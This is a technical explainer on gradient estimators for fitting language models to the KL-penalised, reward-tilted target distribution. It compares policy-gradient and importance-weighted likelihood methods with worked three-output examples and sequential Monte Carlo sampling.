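# Gradient estimators for fitting language models to reward-tilted distributions

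## The reward-tilted target and the two ways to measure distance from it

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it could produce. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, then usually train it again using a reward, a number that rates each output. The reward might be a second model's prediction of how much a person would like the answer, or a one or a zero from a program that checks a calculation. Training for reward alone tends to damage the model in other ways, so the usual objective also penalizes moving away from the model as it was before reward training.

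That combined objective has an exact solution, a probability distribution that multiplies the original model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Training is meant to bring the model close to this target by following gradients estimated from sampled outputs. There are several families of estimator. Policy gradients come from reinforcement learning, weighted likelihood gradients come from treating control as statistical inference, and another family minimises the squared difference between two log-probabilities. Despite their different origins, two of these estimators sometimes differ only by a term whose expected value is zero. Such a term often makes no difference to training, but it is hard to say when it does.

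### Outputs, rewards and the target

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a fixed prompt, the probability of a whole output x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over token sequences, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) also starts from this view. The base model, π0, is the model before reward training. The policy, π, is the model being trained. It has adjustable parameters θ and usually starts as a copy of π0. The reward r(x) is a single number for the whole output.

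The simplest objective is the expected reward, E_π[r(x)], where E_π means an average over outputs drawn from π. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy gives that output all of the probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and distinguishes it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and a flawed reward. Fixing either of those would not prevent collapse, because the objective has no term that favours variety. In practice, collapse makes text less fluent and more repetitive, and the paper cites cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

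The standard remedy is a penalty for leaving the base model, in the form of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)].

This is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. It is also not symmetric: the average runs over samples from the first argument, so swapping the two gives a different quantity. The penalised objective is

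J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where β > 0, the temperature, sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure from π0.

To find the maximum, define the reward-tilted target p* and its normalising constant, the partition function Z:

p*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ_x π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

Solving the first equation for the reward gives r(x) = β·log p*(x) − β·log π0(x) + β·log Z. Now put this in place of r in the objective, and write the penalty out as the average of β·log π(x) − β·log π0(x). The two log π0 terms cancel, which leaves

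J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π = p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the unique maximiser and β·log Z is the best attainable value. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead proves uniqueness from the fact that J is strictly concave in π. These results require Z to be positive and finite, and the expectations and divergences in the formula to be finite. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states these mild conditions explicitly.

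The identity gives both the location of the maximum and the amount by which any other policy falls short of it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the form J(p*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖p*), so a policy's shortfall on the objective is β times its divergence from the target. Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same problem as matching p*, at least when the match is measured by KL(π‖p*).

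The target p* also gives positive probability to every output that the base model π0 does, because the exponential of a finite reward is always positive. Trained models may stop well short of p*, so they may not share this property.

### Three outputs in numbers

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2 and 4, so the least probable output has the highest reward. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. These sum to Z = 1.9, and dividing by Z gives p* ≈ (0.263, 0.316, 0.421).

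B's reward is well above A's, yet its probability rises only from 0.3 to 0.316. Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes it, so an output gains probability only if its own exp(r/β) exceeds Z. B's factor is 2, just above Z at 1.9.

Setting β = 1 makes the rewards 0, 0.693 and 1.386, and the objective is then easy to evaluate for a few policies.

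| Policy | Expected reward | KL(π‖π0) | J(π) | KL(π‖p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.485 | 0 | 0.485 | 0.157 |
| Target p* | 0.803 | 0.161 | 0.642 | 0 |
| Always C | 1.386 | 1.609 | −0.223 | 0.865 |

In each row, the last two columns sum to log 1.9 ≈ 0.642, as the identity requires. The policy that always answers C has the highest reward by a wide margin, but at this temperature it does worse on the full objective than the unchanged model.

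Changing the temperature β while keeping the rewards fixed changes the target. Halving β squares the factors, giving 1, 4 and 16, and p* becomes roughly (0.102, 0.245, 0.653). Doubling β takes the square roots of the original factors and gives (0.378, 0.320, 0.302), which is much closer to the base model. As β goes to zero, the target approaches the collapsed policy that always answers C.

### Easy to score, hard to sample

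With only three outputs, a program could compute p* and sample from it without any training. But for real outputs, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them, which is far too many to enumerate.

Scoring a single output still takes little compute. It requires only log π0(x) from the base model and r(x) from the reward function, because log π0(x) + r(x)/β is the log-probability of x under the target, up to the unknown constant log Z. This constant cancels when two outputs are compared. For example, C is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely as A under p*, whatever the value of Z.

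Sampling is harder, because a language model writes from left to right and would need the target's probabilities for the next token. Rohatgi and colleagues give the exact rule. Each candidate token's probability under the base model is multiplied by the value of the text with that token added, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The value of a partial text is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might complete it. In general, this value is also hard to compute, because it averages over exponentially many completions.

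Rejection sampling does not need the value function. It draws a complete output from π0 and keeps it with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this as a way to turn unnormalised weights into exact samples. In the three-output case, a sampler can keep A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/2 and C always. On average, it then keeps 47.5% of its draws, so it needs about 2.1 draws per sample.

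The number of attempts grows with the largest value of p*(x)/π0(x), which can be enormous for long outputs. In one example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes a string of letters, choosing each one uniformly from three, and the target forbids one of the three. Each letter has a two-thirds chance of being allowed, so only about one in 4×10^17 strings of 100 letters is accepted. A sampler that could reject letter by letter would need 1.5 attempts per letter on average.

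Such a sampler needs the value function, though, and small errors in a learned approximation can accumulate over a long output. In the same example, suppose the approximation is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is one particular permitted letter. We can measure the effect by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For strings of H letters, the distance between the resulting distribution and the target is of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

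A program can score text under both the target and the policy, but it can easily draw samples only from the policy. The goal of training is to make the policy resemble the target, after which sampling takes little compute.

### Reward as evidence

Rejection sampling also shows that p* is a Bayesian posterior. The procedure is equivalent to attaching to each draw from the base model a random event that occurs with probability 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C, and keeping the draws for which the event occurs. The kept draws follow p*, so p* is the base model's distribution conditional on the event.

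This is the idea behind control as inference, a framework that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, lays out for agents in general. At each step t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. Levine adds a binary variable O_t, which equals one if the step is "optimal", and defines its probability through the reward:

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

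The reward is thus the log-likelihood of optimality. Levine grants that this definition looks arbitrary at first. It is justified because conditioning on every step being optimal makes the posterior probability of a whole trajectory proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward. Dividing the rewards by a temperature gives the same tilt as in p*.

The definition requires rewards of zero or less, because probabilities cannot exceed one. If the reward has an upper bound, subtracting the maximum from every reward meets this requirement. The subtraction rescales Z but leaves p* unchanged. In the three-output case, the factors 1, 2 and 4 become 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and Z becomes 0.475, which is the overall probability of the event under the base model.

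Korbak and colleagues apply the framework to language models by using the base model π0 as the prior. Levine's derivation uses a uniform prior over actions, which leads to a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading probability widely. With π0 as the prior, this bonus becomes the KL penalty. On this account, the penalty is part of the problem's definition, as the prior is in any Bayesian calculation, rather than a correction added to reward maximisation.

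The connection to the training objective runs through a standard inequality. Write O for the event that the whole output is optimal, and let r be the reward after subtracting its maximum. Then

log p(O = 1) = log E_π[π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/π(x)] ≥ E_π[log(π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/π(x))] = J(π)/β.

The first step rewrites a sum over π0 as an average over π, which is valid if π gives some probability to every output that π0 does. The second applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, and variational inference, a common method for approximating posteriors, chooses π to raise it. The gap between the two sides equals KL(π‖p*), so the inequality and the earlier identity carry the same information.

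Text generation is an easy case for this framework because the state is the text so far, and adding a token changes it deterministically. Levine shows that when the environment is random, conditioning on success tilts the environment's behaviour along with the agent's. The resulting policy acts as if it could partly control luck, so it takes risks it should not. The solution is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and adjust only the policy. This matters for a language model that calls a search engine or talks with a person, because the model does not generate some of the text in its trajectory.

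Korbak and colleagues argue that the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. A bad result can come from a target that fails to capture what people wanted, or from a policy that never got close to a good target. The choice of estimator affects the second problem. Researchers disagree about whether p* is the right target, but we can evaluate how close an estimator brings the policy to p* without resolving that disagreement.

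### Reverse and forward KL

KL(π‖p*), the divergence in the identity above, is the reverse KL. It averages over samples from the policy, so we can estimate it, up to log Z, from text the policy has just generated. The forward KL, KL(p*‖π), averages over samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) states that nobody can draw those samples directly, so methods that minimise the forward KL have to approximate them.

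The two KL divergences penalise different mistakes. Consider a policy that never produces A and splits its probability between B and C in the target's proportions. Its reverse KL is only about 0.305, because the average is over the policy's own outputs, B and C. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target produces A about a quarter of the time and the policy gives it zero probability. This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" (it can be low when the policy fits only some of the target's peaks) and forward KL "mass-covering".

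If the policy can represent p* exactly, both divergences are zero only at p*, so the choice between them affects how training proceeds but not the optimum. A real model may have no parameters that produce p*, and then the two divergences can have different best fits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this problem for models that write token by token. Even then, the shorthand is only a rough guide. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the reward, the base model and the strength of the penalty together shape the target, which may already be concentrated on a few outputs before any fitting.

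### Gradients from samples

Minimising either divergence by gradient descent requires its gradient, the vector of rates at which the divergence changes with each parameter in θ. The exact gradient is a sum over all possible outputs, so it is as intractable as Z. A gradient estimator approximates it from a batch of sampled outputs. The estimator's bias is the difference between its average over all possible batches and the true gradient, and its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. Averaging N independent single-sample estimates divides the variance by N but does not reduce a bias they all share.

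There is an obstacle to building one. To estimate an expectation E_π[f(x)] it is enough to sample and average, but its gradient involves θ through the distribution that generates the samples, and f may be a black box that no one can differentiate. The log-derivative trick deals with this. Suppose f does not depend on θ, and write ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. Since ∇log π(x) = ∇π(x)/π(x),

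∇E_π[f(x)] = Σ_x f(x)·∇π(x) = Σ_x π(x)·f(x)·∇log π(x) = E_π[f(x)·∇log π(x)].

The last expression is an average over samples from π. For each sample, a program computes f(x) and multiplies it by ∇log π(x), which it gets by differentiating the model's log-probability. If f does depend on θ, the product rule adds another term, E_π[∇f(x)].

The vector ∇log π(x), called the score of x, points in the direction that raises the log-probability of x fastest. The number multiplying the score is the coefficient, and its sign determines whether the update makes the sampled output x more or less likely.

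The score has one property on which a great deal depends. Its average over samples from π is zero:

E_π[∇log π(x)] = Σ_x π(x)·∇π(x)/π(x) = ∇Σ_x π(x) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum, which equals the expected score under the model, is zero. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) uses this to remove a leftover term from the gradient of KL-penalised reward. An estimator can also include or leave out any constant times the score without changing its expected value. Baselines, which are numbers subtracted from the coefficient to reduce variance, rely on this property.

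Zero on average is not the same as small. Give the three-output policy one adjustable number per output, called a logit, and let the probabilities be proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The score of an output then has a simple form: one minus its probability in its own position, and minus the probability of each other output in the remaining positions. With the policy still equal to the base model, the scores are

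A: (0.5, −0.3, −0.2)

B: (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2)

C: (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8)

These vectors sum to zero when weighted by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But a training step that draws C uses the full third vector, with nothing to offset it.

The cancellation also depends on which distribution the samples come from. Weighting the same three vectors by p* instead gives an average of about (−0.237, 0.016, 0.221), which is the target's probabilities minus the policy's. Adding a constant multiple of the score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged when the policy generates its own training data, but generally changes it when the samples come from another distribution.

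## The policy-gradient estimator

The policy-gradient estimator is the most direct way to raise the penalised reward J. The policy writes a batch of outputs, a program rates each one, and the update moves each output's log-probability up or down in proportion to its rating. By the identity J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p*), the gradient of J is

∇J = −β·∇KL(π‖p*).

Following it therefore lowers the reverse KL. It remains to write the gradient as an average over samples.

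### A reward that depends on the parameters

The first step is to move the penalty inside the average:

J(π) = E_π[R(x)], where R(x) = r(x) − β·log(π(x)/π0(x)).

R is a penalised reward for a single output. Unlike r, it depends on θ, because it contains log π(x). The log-derivative trick therefore leaves two terms:

∇J = E_π[∇R(x)] + E_π[R(x)·∇log π(x)].

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, call these the reward-gradient term and the policy-gradient term. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside the model, so ∇R is zero for every output and only the policy-gradient term exists. Here ∇R(x) = −β·∇log π(x), which is not zero for any particular output. But it is a constant times the score, and the score averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the reward-gradient term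 vanishes. Dividing what is left by β gives

∇J/β = E_π[(r(x)/β − log(π(x)/π0(x)))·∇log π(x)].

A training program computes the coefficient, r(x)/β − log(π(x)/π0(x)), as a plain number and differentiates only log π(x).

This cancellation relies on the penalty being a logarithm. As a counterexample, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues consider the "reward" π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/π(x). Its average under π is Z for any policy that can produce every output, so the true gradient is zero and the two terms must cancel each other. Keeping only the policy-gradient term would mean following the gradient of some other objective. (That other objective turns out to be useful: following it lowers the forward KL.)

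We can also write the coefficient in terms of the target. Substituting the definition of p* gives

r(x)/β − log(π(x)/π0(x)) = log Z + log(p*(x)/π(x)).

Computing the left-hand side does not require Z. The right-hand side is the target's log-probability for x minus the policy's, plus the constant log Z, which does not affect the expected update. When π = p*, the coefficient is log Z for every output, so the expected update is zero, although a single sample still contributes log Z times its score. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) derives as a condition for optimality that the penalised reward is constant across all outputs the base model can produce, which is the same fact.

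Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, tried the estimator on problems small enough to compute p* exactly. They started the policy at the base model and tracked KL(π‖p*) during training. The divergence fell, then levelled off above zero, at a lower value when they used more samples per gradient. We would expect this if sampling noise keeps the policy moving around near the target.

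### One step with three outputs

In the three-output example with β = 1, the policy starts equal to the base model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The log-ratio is then zero for every output, and the coefficients are just the rewards: 0 for A, 0.693 for B and 1.386 for C. Multiplying each output's score by its coefficient gives the update from one draw:

A: (0, 0, 0)

B: (−0.347, 0.485, −0.139)

C: (−0.693, −0.416, 1.109)

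Weighting these updates by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives an expected update of about (−0.243, 0.062, 0.180). Only A's logit falls, because every draw of B or C lowers it and drawing A changes nothing.

For a policy with one logit per output, the expected update to an output's logit is the output's probability times the difference between that output's coefficient and the average coefficient. The average here is 0.485, so the expected update to C's logit is 0.2 × (1.386 − 0.485) = 0.180.

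Adding the expected update to the logits once changes the policy to about (0.412, 0.336, 0.252) and raises J from 0.485 to 0.565, where the maximum is 0.642. B's probability is now above its target of 0.316 and will have to fall later. The gradient is the direction in which J rises fastest per unit change in the logits, and this direction generally does not lead straight to p*.

### Outputs the policy rarely or never writes

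Each output's expected update is proportional to its probability under the policy, so training does little to raise the probability of good outputs that the policy rarely produces.

Suppose C's probability were 0.001, with A and B sharing the rest in their original proportions. The log-ratio would then raise C's coefficient to about 6.7, nearly five times its starting value, but the expected push on C's logit would fall from 0.180 to about 0.007. The KL penalty favours raising C's probability, and the target gives C a probability of 0.421, but C's coefficient enters the estimate only when the policy samples C.

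A finite batch may not include C, the best output. Eight draws from the starting policy contain no C about 17% of the time. In such a batch, C's reward has no effect on the update, and each draw of B lowers C's logit. A real language model shares parameters across outputs instead of having a separate logit for each, so an update on one text also changes the probability of similar texts. An output missing from the batch may gain probability this way, or because the update lowers the probability of competing outputs, but its own reward has no influence.

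### Removing the penalty

Without the KL penalty, the coefficient is the reward alone. In the example, removing the penalty does not change the first step, because π starts at π0 and the log-ratio is zero until π changes.

But the end point is very different. By the same shortcut, the expected update is zero only when every output the policy still produces has the same reward. A, B and C have different rewards, so this happens only for policies that always give one answer, and the best of these always gives C. Cao and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Expected reward is linear in the output probabilities, so its maximum typically lies on the boundary of the set of distributions, where some probabilities are zero. The curvature of the KL penalty moves the maximum away from that boundary.

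Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that if several outputs tie for the highest reward, any policy that maximizes expected reward puts probability only on them. Ties are common when the reward is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Every policy that is always correct has the same expected reward, whether it writes one solution every time or a thousand different ones. With the penalty, the only optimum is p*, which keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the base model.

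### From whole outputs to tokens

A language model's log-probability for an output is a sum over tokens, and so are the score and the log-ratio. Write s_t for the score of token t, the gradient of its log-probability given the text before it. Write δ_t for that token's log-ratio, the log of its probability under π divided by its probability under π0. For an output of T tokens, the estimator is

(r(x)/β − δ_1 − … − δ_T)·(s_1 + … + s_T).

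Multiplying this out pairs every log-ratio with every token's score, including pairs such as δ_3·s_10, in which the log-ratio comes from an earlier token. Those pairs average to zero. Once the first nine tokens are fixed, δ_3 is a fixed number, and the average of s_10 over the policy's choices for the tenth token is zero for the same reason that the score of a whole output averages to zero. Tang and Munos use this argument to drop every pair in which the log-ratio comes first, which leaves

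Σ_t (r(x)/β − δ_t − δ_(t+1) − … − δ_T)·s_t.

An output of 100 tokens has 10,000 such pairs, and this removes 4,950 of them. The expected gradient is unchanged.

The same argument applies to rewards that arrive during an output. A reward given before token t cannot depend on token t, so its product with s_t averages to zero. Each token's score therefore has to be multiplied only by the sum of rewards from that point on, which is called the return in reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's rating usually arrives at the end of the text, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Every token's return then includes the same rating, and only the sum of the remaining log-ratios differs between tokens.

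The gradient term for each token must include the log-ratios of later tokens. Suppose a model's first token is either "a" or "b", and the policy matches the base model on this token and on everything after "a". After "b" the policy has drifted, and the KL divergence at the second token is 2. If each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio, the penalty contributes no gradient at the first token, because δ_1 is zero. The correct gradient lowers the probability of "b", because the text that follows it has an average penalty of 2β.

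Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that a widely used algorithm omits these later terms. They restored the terms when training models on mathematics. In the main large-model experiment, this raised pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and the policy drifted less than with the usual penalties.

### REINFORCE and KL-control

The estimator without the penalty is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks whose units choose their outputs at random. After each trial, every weight changes by α·(r − b)·e, where α is a learning rate, r is the reward, b is a baseline and e is the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's output with respect to that weight. Williams named the method REINFORCE, an acronym for the parts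 of this formula.

Williams proved that if all weights share one learning rate α, the average update is α times the gradient of expected reward, for any baseline that does not depend on the unit's output. When a single reward arrives after many steps, the paper's update multiplies the reward by the sum of the e terms from all the steps. For a language model, this update is the reward times the score of the whole output.

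The penalty comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory that penalizes a controller for departing from a system's default behaviour. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues trace it from work by Todorov in 2007 and Kappen and colleagues in 2012 to language models. Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action, and Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 with a policy-gradient method. Ziegler and colleagues mention the optimal policy p* briefly but don't derive it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved its connection to the reverse KL.

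### Variants in use in 2025 and 2026

Most current methods keep the basic form, a coefficient times a score, but change how they compute the coefficient. They also tend to reuse samples. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one to four gradient steps per batch is common. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, so many methods multiply by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's and limit, or clip, its effect. The table is based on Lambert's comparison.

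| Method | What it subtracts from the reward | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | A simple baseline, such as an average reward | None |
| RLOO | The mean reward of the other outputs for the same prompt | None |
| PPO | A learned prediction of the return at each token | Per token, clipped |
| GRPO | The group's mean reward; then divides by its standard deviation | Per token, clipped |
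| GSPO | As GRPO | Per output, clipped |
| CISPO | As GRPO | Per token; clips the weight but keeps every token's gradient |

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) was the standard choice in early training on human preferences. Its learned prediction commonly requires a second model about as large as the policy. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) avoids the second model by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with GRPO, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists GRPO as widely used for such models. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer variants, including GSPO, which it connects with the latest Qwen3 models, and DAPO, a modification of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that filters samples and clips asymmetrically.

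GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the objective. For a reward of zero or one and a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability p, Yao and colleagues show that the expected gradient is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 when p is one half and about 10 when p is 1%. GRPO therefore does not follow the gradient of J exactly, and its optimum generally differs from p* even with a correct KL penalty.

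The methods also differ in where they put the penalty. PPO normally subtracts it from the reward at each token, as in the derivation above, while the original GRPO adds a separate KL estimate (usually one called k3) to the loss. These two approaches can have different gradients. Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that it has become less common as training has moved from human preferences to automatically checked answers. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the policy and the base model would not fit in the memory of its two processors at the same time. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still includes a KL estimate, corrected for samples drawn from an older policy. Without a penalty, the variety that remains among equally rewarded answers depends on where training started, how the updates went and when training stopped.

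## Posterior-weighted likelihood estimators from control as inference

A policy gradient barely raises the probability of a good output that the policy rarely generates. Developers could avoid this problem by using maximum likelihood to fit the policy to samples from the target p*, just as they first fitted the base model to human text. Control as inference suggests this approach because it treats p* as a posterior, and statisticians routinely fit models to posterior samples. But sampling from p* takes a lot of compute, so practical estimators sample from the policy instead and weight each output by how much more likely it is under p* than under the policy.

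### From imitation to weighted samples

Written out, the forward KL is

KL(p*‖π) = E_p*[log p*(x)] − E_p*[log π(x)].

The first average does not involve θ. In the second, θ appears only in log π(x), because the samples come from p*, so the gradient moves straight inside the average:

−∇KL(p*‖π) = E_p*[∇log π(x)].

Every sample from p* has a coefficient of one. The reward enters only by determining how often p* produces each output.

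Multiplying and dividing by π(x) turns this into an average over the policy's own samples:

E_p*[∇log π(x)] = Σ_x π(x)·(p*(x)/π(x))·∇log π(x) = E_π[(p*(x)/π(x))·∇log π(x)].

This requires the policy to give nonzero probability to every output that has nonzero probability under the target. The ratio p*(x)/π(x) is an importance weight, so an output three times as likely under the target as under the policy counts three times. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues credit the estimator to Parshakova and co-authors, who introduced it in 2019 as the distributional policy gradient (DPG). Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman applied it to pre-trained language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. DPG works for any target whose unnormalised probabilities a program can compute, including some that no reward for single outputs can define, such as one where half of all generated texts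 mention women.

The policy gradient's coefficient is log(p*(x)/π(x)) plus a constant, and DPG's is p*(x)/π(x). Adding a constant to either coefficient doesn't change the expected update when samples come from π, so we can compare log(p*/π) with p*/π − 1. These are 0.095 and 0.1 for an output that is 10% more likely under p* than under π, and about 6 and 399 for one that is 400 times more likely. The two estimators therefore have nearly the same expected update when π is close to p* and very different ones when it is far away.

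DPG weights the score, ∇log π, by p*/π. It does not maximise p*/π as an expected reward, because that expectation is always one. DPG omits the reward-gradient term, −(p*/π)·∇log π, which would cancel the weighted score for every output, not only on average. A training program must therefore hold the weight fixed while it differentiates log π. Differentiating the whole product (p*/π)·log π would multiply the score's coefficient by 1 − log π(x), which is 101 for a text whose log-probability is −100.

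### The same step with a different estimator

When the policy is π0, the weights for A, B and C are 0.526, 1.053 and 2.105. DPG's expected update is the target's probabilities minus the policy's, about (−0.237, 0.016, 0.221), compared with (−0.243, 0.062, 0.180) for the policy gradient. Both lower A's logit by about the same amount, but the policy gradient raises B's about four times as much, because its coefficients grow linearly with the reward while DPG's grow exponentially.

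Adding DPG's expected update to the logits once gives the policy (0.416, 0.321, 0.263) and J ≈ 0.570. This is slightly higher than the 0.565 that the policy gradient reached, because the DPG vector is about 5% longer. For small steps of equal length, the policy gradient raises J faster because it is the gradient of J.

The gap is much larger when C's probability is 0.001. The policy gradient's expected push on C's logit was then about 0.007. DPG's is 0.421 − 0.001 = 0.420, because the weight's denominator cancels C's low probability. But all of that push comes from the one draw in a thousand that is C, which has a weight of 421. The other draws raise only the logits of A and B. A method's expected update can therefore be excellent even when its sampled updates almost never resemble it.

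The choice of divergence may matter less in practice than the formulas suggest. *A Closer Look at Gradient Estimators with Reinforcement Learning as Inference* (Lavington et al., 2021) found that it rarely had a major effect on sample efficiency in off-policy reinforcement learning, though it did affect how much computation the method needed and how easy it was to implement.

### Weights without the partition function

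DPG's weight contains p*(x), and hence the unknown Z. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues handle this by estimating Z, which they also use as a baseline to reduce variance. The alternative is self-normalisation, which replaces Z with a quantity from the batch itself:

1. Draw N outputs x_1, …, x_N from the policy.
2. For each one, compute log w_i = log π0(x_i) + r(x_i)/β − log π(x_i).
3. Subtract the largest of these values from all of them, to avoid numerical overflow, and exponentiate.
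4. Divide each result by the sum over the batch, so that the normalised weights v_i add up to one.
5. Update the parameters in the direction v_1·∇log π(x_1) + … + v_N·∇log π(x_N).

Any constant factor in the weights cancels in step 4, so Z isn't needed. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that the plain average of the w_i is an unbiased estimate of Z, but an expectation computed with normalised weights is biased because the same samples determine both the numerator and the denominator.

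The bias is easiest to see with N = 1. The single weight is then one whatever the output, so the reward has no effect. The update is the score of the sampled output, and its expected value is zero. With two draws from the base model, the reward matters only when the draws differ. The table gives the exact expected updates for the three-output example, rounded to three decimals.

| Batch size | A | B | C |
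|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.110 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| 8 | −0.207 | 0.026 | 0.181 |
| No limit | −0.237 | 0.016 | 0.221 |

With eight samples, the average update toward C is about 82% as large as it should be. For large batches, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the batch size. Averaging the updates from many small batches does not remove the bias, so one batch of 64 samples for a prompt gives a less biased update than eight batches of 8.

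### Effective sample size

A batch of a thousand outputs is not worth much if one of them carries most of the weight. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size,

ESS = (w_1 + … + w_N)² / (w_1² + … + w_N²).

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches one when a single weight dominates. When π = p*, every w_i equals Z, so the ESS is N. In the example, the ESS is about 74% of N for large batches from π0.

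Suppose again that C has probability 0.001, with A and B sharing the rest in their original proportions. A typical batch of 1,000 samples contains one C. Before normalisation, C's weight is 800 and the weights of A and B are about 0.8 and 1.6, so the ESS is about 5.6. But 37% of batches this size contain no C, and their ESS is about 890. It is high because the output that matters most is missing. The ESS can show that a few samples dominate a batch, but not that a good output was never sampled.

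The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. Suppose the tokens are independent and the mismatch between policy and target at each token reduces the ESS by 5%. After 100 tokens, a batch of 1,000 samples has an ESS of about six, and the batch size needed to keep the same ESS grows exponentially with length. Real tokens are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why researchers try to correct the sampling before the text is complete.

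### Steering partial outputs towards the target

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. It keeps K partial texts, extends each by a token, and then resamples by drawing K texts with replacement from the current set, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Resampling tends to copy promising texts and drop poor ones. When the reward is available only at the end, the method needs some way to tell which partial texts are promising.

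In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, as Zhao and colleagues apply it to language models, a learned function called a twist provides this information. The ideal twist is the intractable value function that an exact token-by-token sampler would need. If the base model supplies the next token, a text's weight at that step is its new twist divided by its old one, so resampling is more likely to keep texts whose twist has just risen. At the final token, the true exp(r/β) replaces the twist.

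In the example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the target forbids one of three letters, so sampling whole strings of 100 letters almost never produces a valid one. A sampler with 64 partial strings needs only a twist that is zero once the forbidden letter has appeared and equal for all other strings. At each step, about a third of the strings fail, and the sampler replaces them with copies of the others. The chance that all 64 fail at the same step is about 3×10^−31, so the sampler almost always finishes with 64 valid strings. They are not independent samples, though, because copies share their early letters.

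Errors in a learned twist make the weights more uneven, but the estimate of Z stays unbiased for any twists because the final step uses the true reward. Expectations and samples based on normalised weights are still biased when K is finite.

The learned twists can also be used to choose tokens, by replacing the exact value function in the token-by-token rule. Zhao and colleagues tested both uses on a small story-writing model, with a target distribution that kept only stories a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model writes such stories so rarely that rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of draws. Weighting complete base-model stories generally failed because no story in the batch met the threshold. Resampling with learned twists eventually gave nearly exact samples, and choosing tokens with the twists did so with orders of magnitude fewer stories.

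The paper introduced a contrastive method for learning the twists. It raises the twist on prefixes of texts sampled exactly or approximately from the target, and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists make too common. The target samples can come from the sequential sampler itself, so better twists produce better training data for the next round.

The same experiments compared how closely several trained samplers, including DPG and PPO, matched their targets. Each cell gives the reverse KL, then the forward KL; lower is better.

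| Task | Contrastive twists | DPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.11, 1.07 | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.98, 1.32 |
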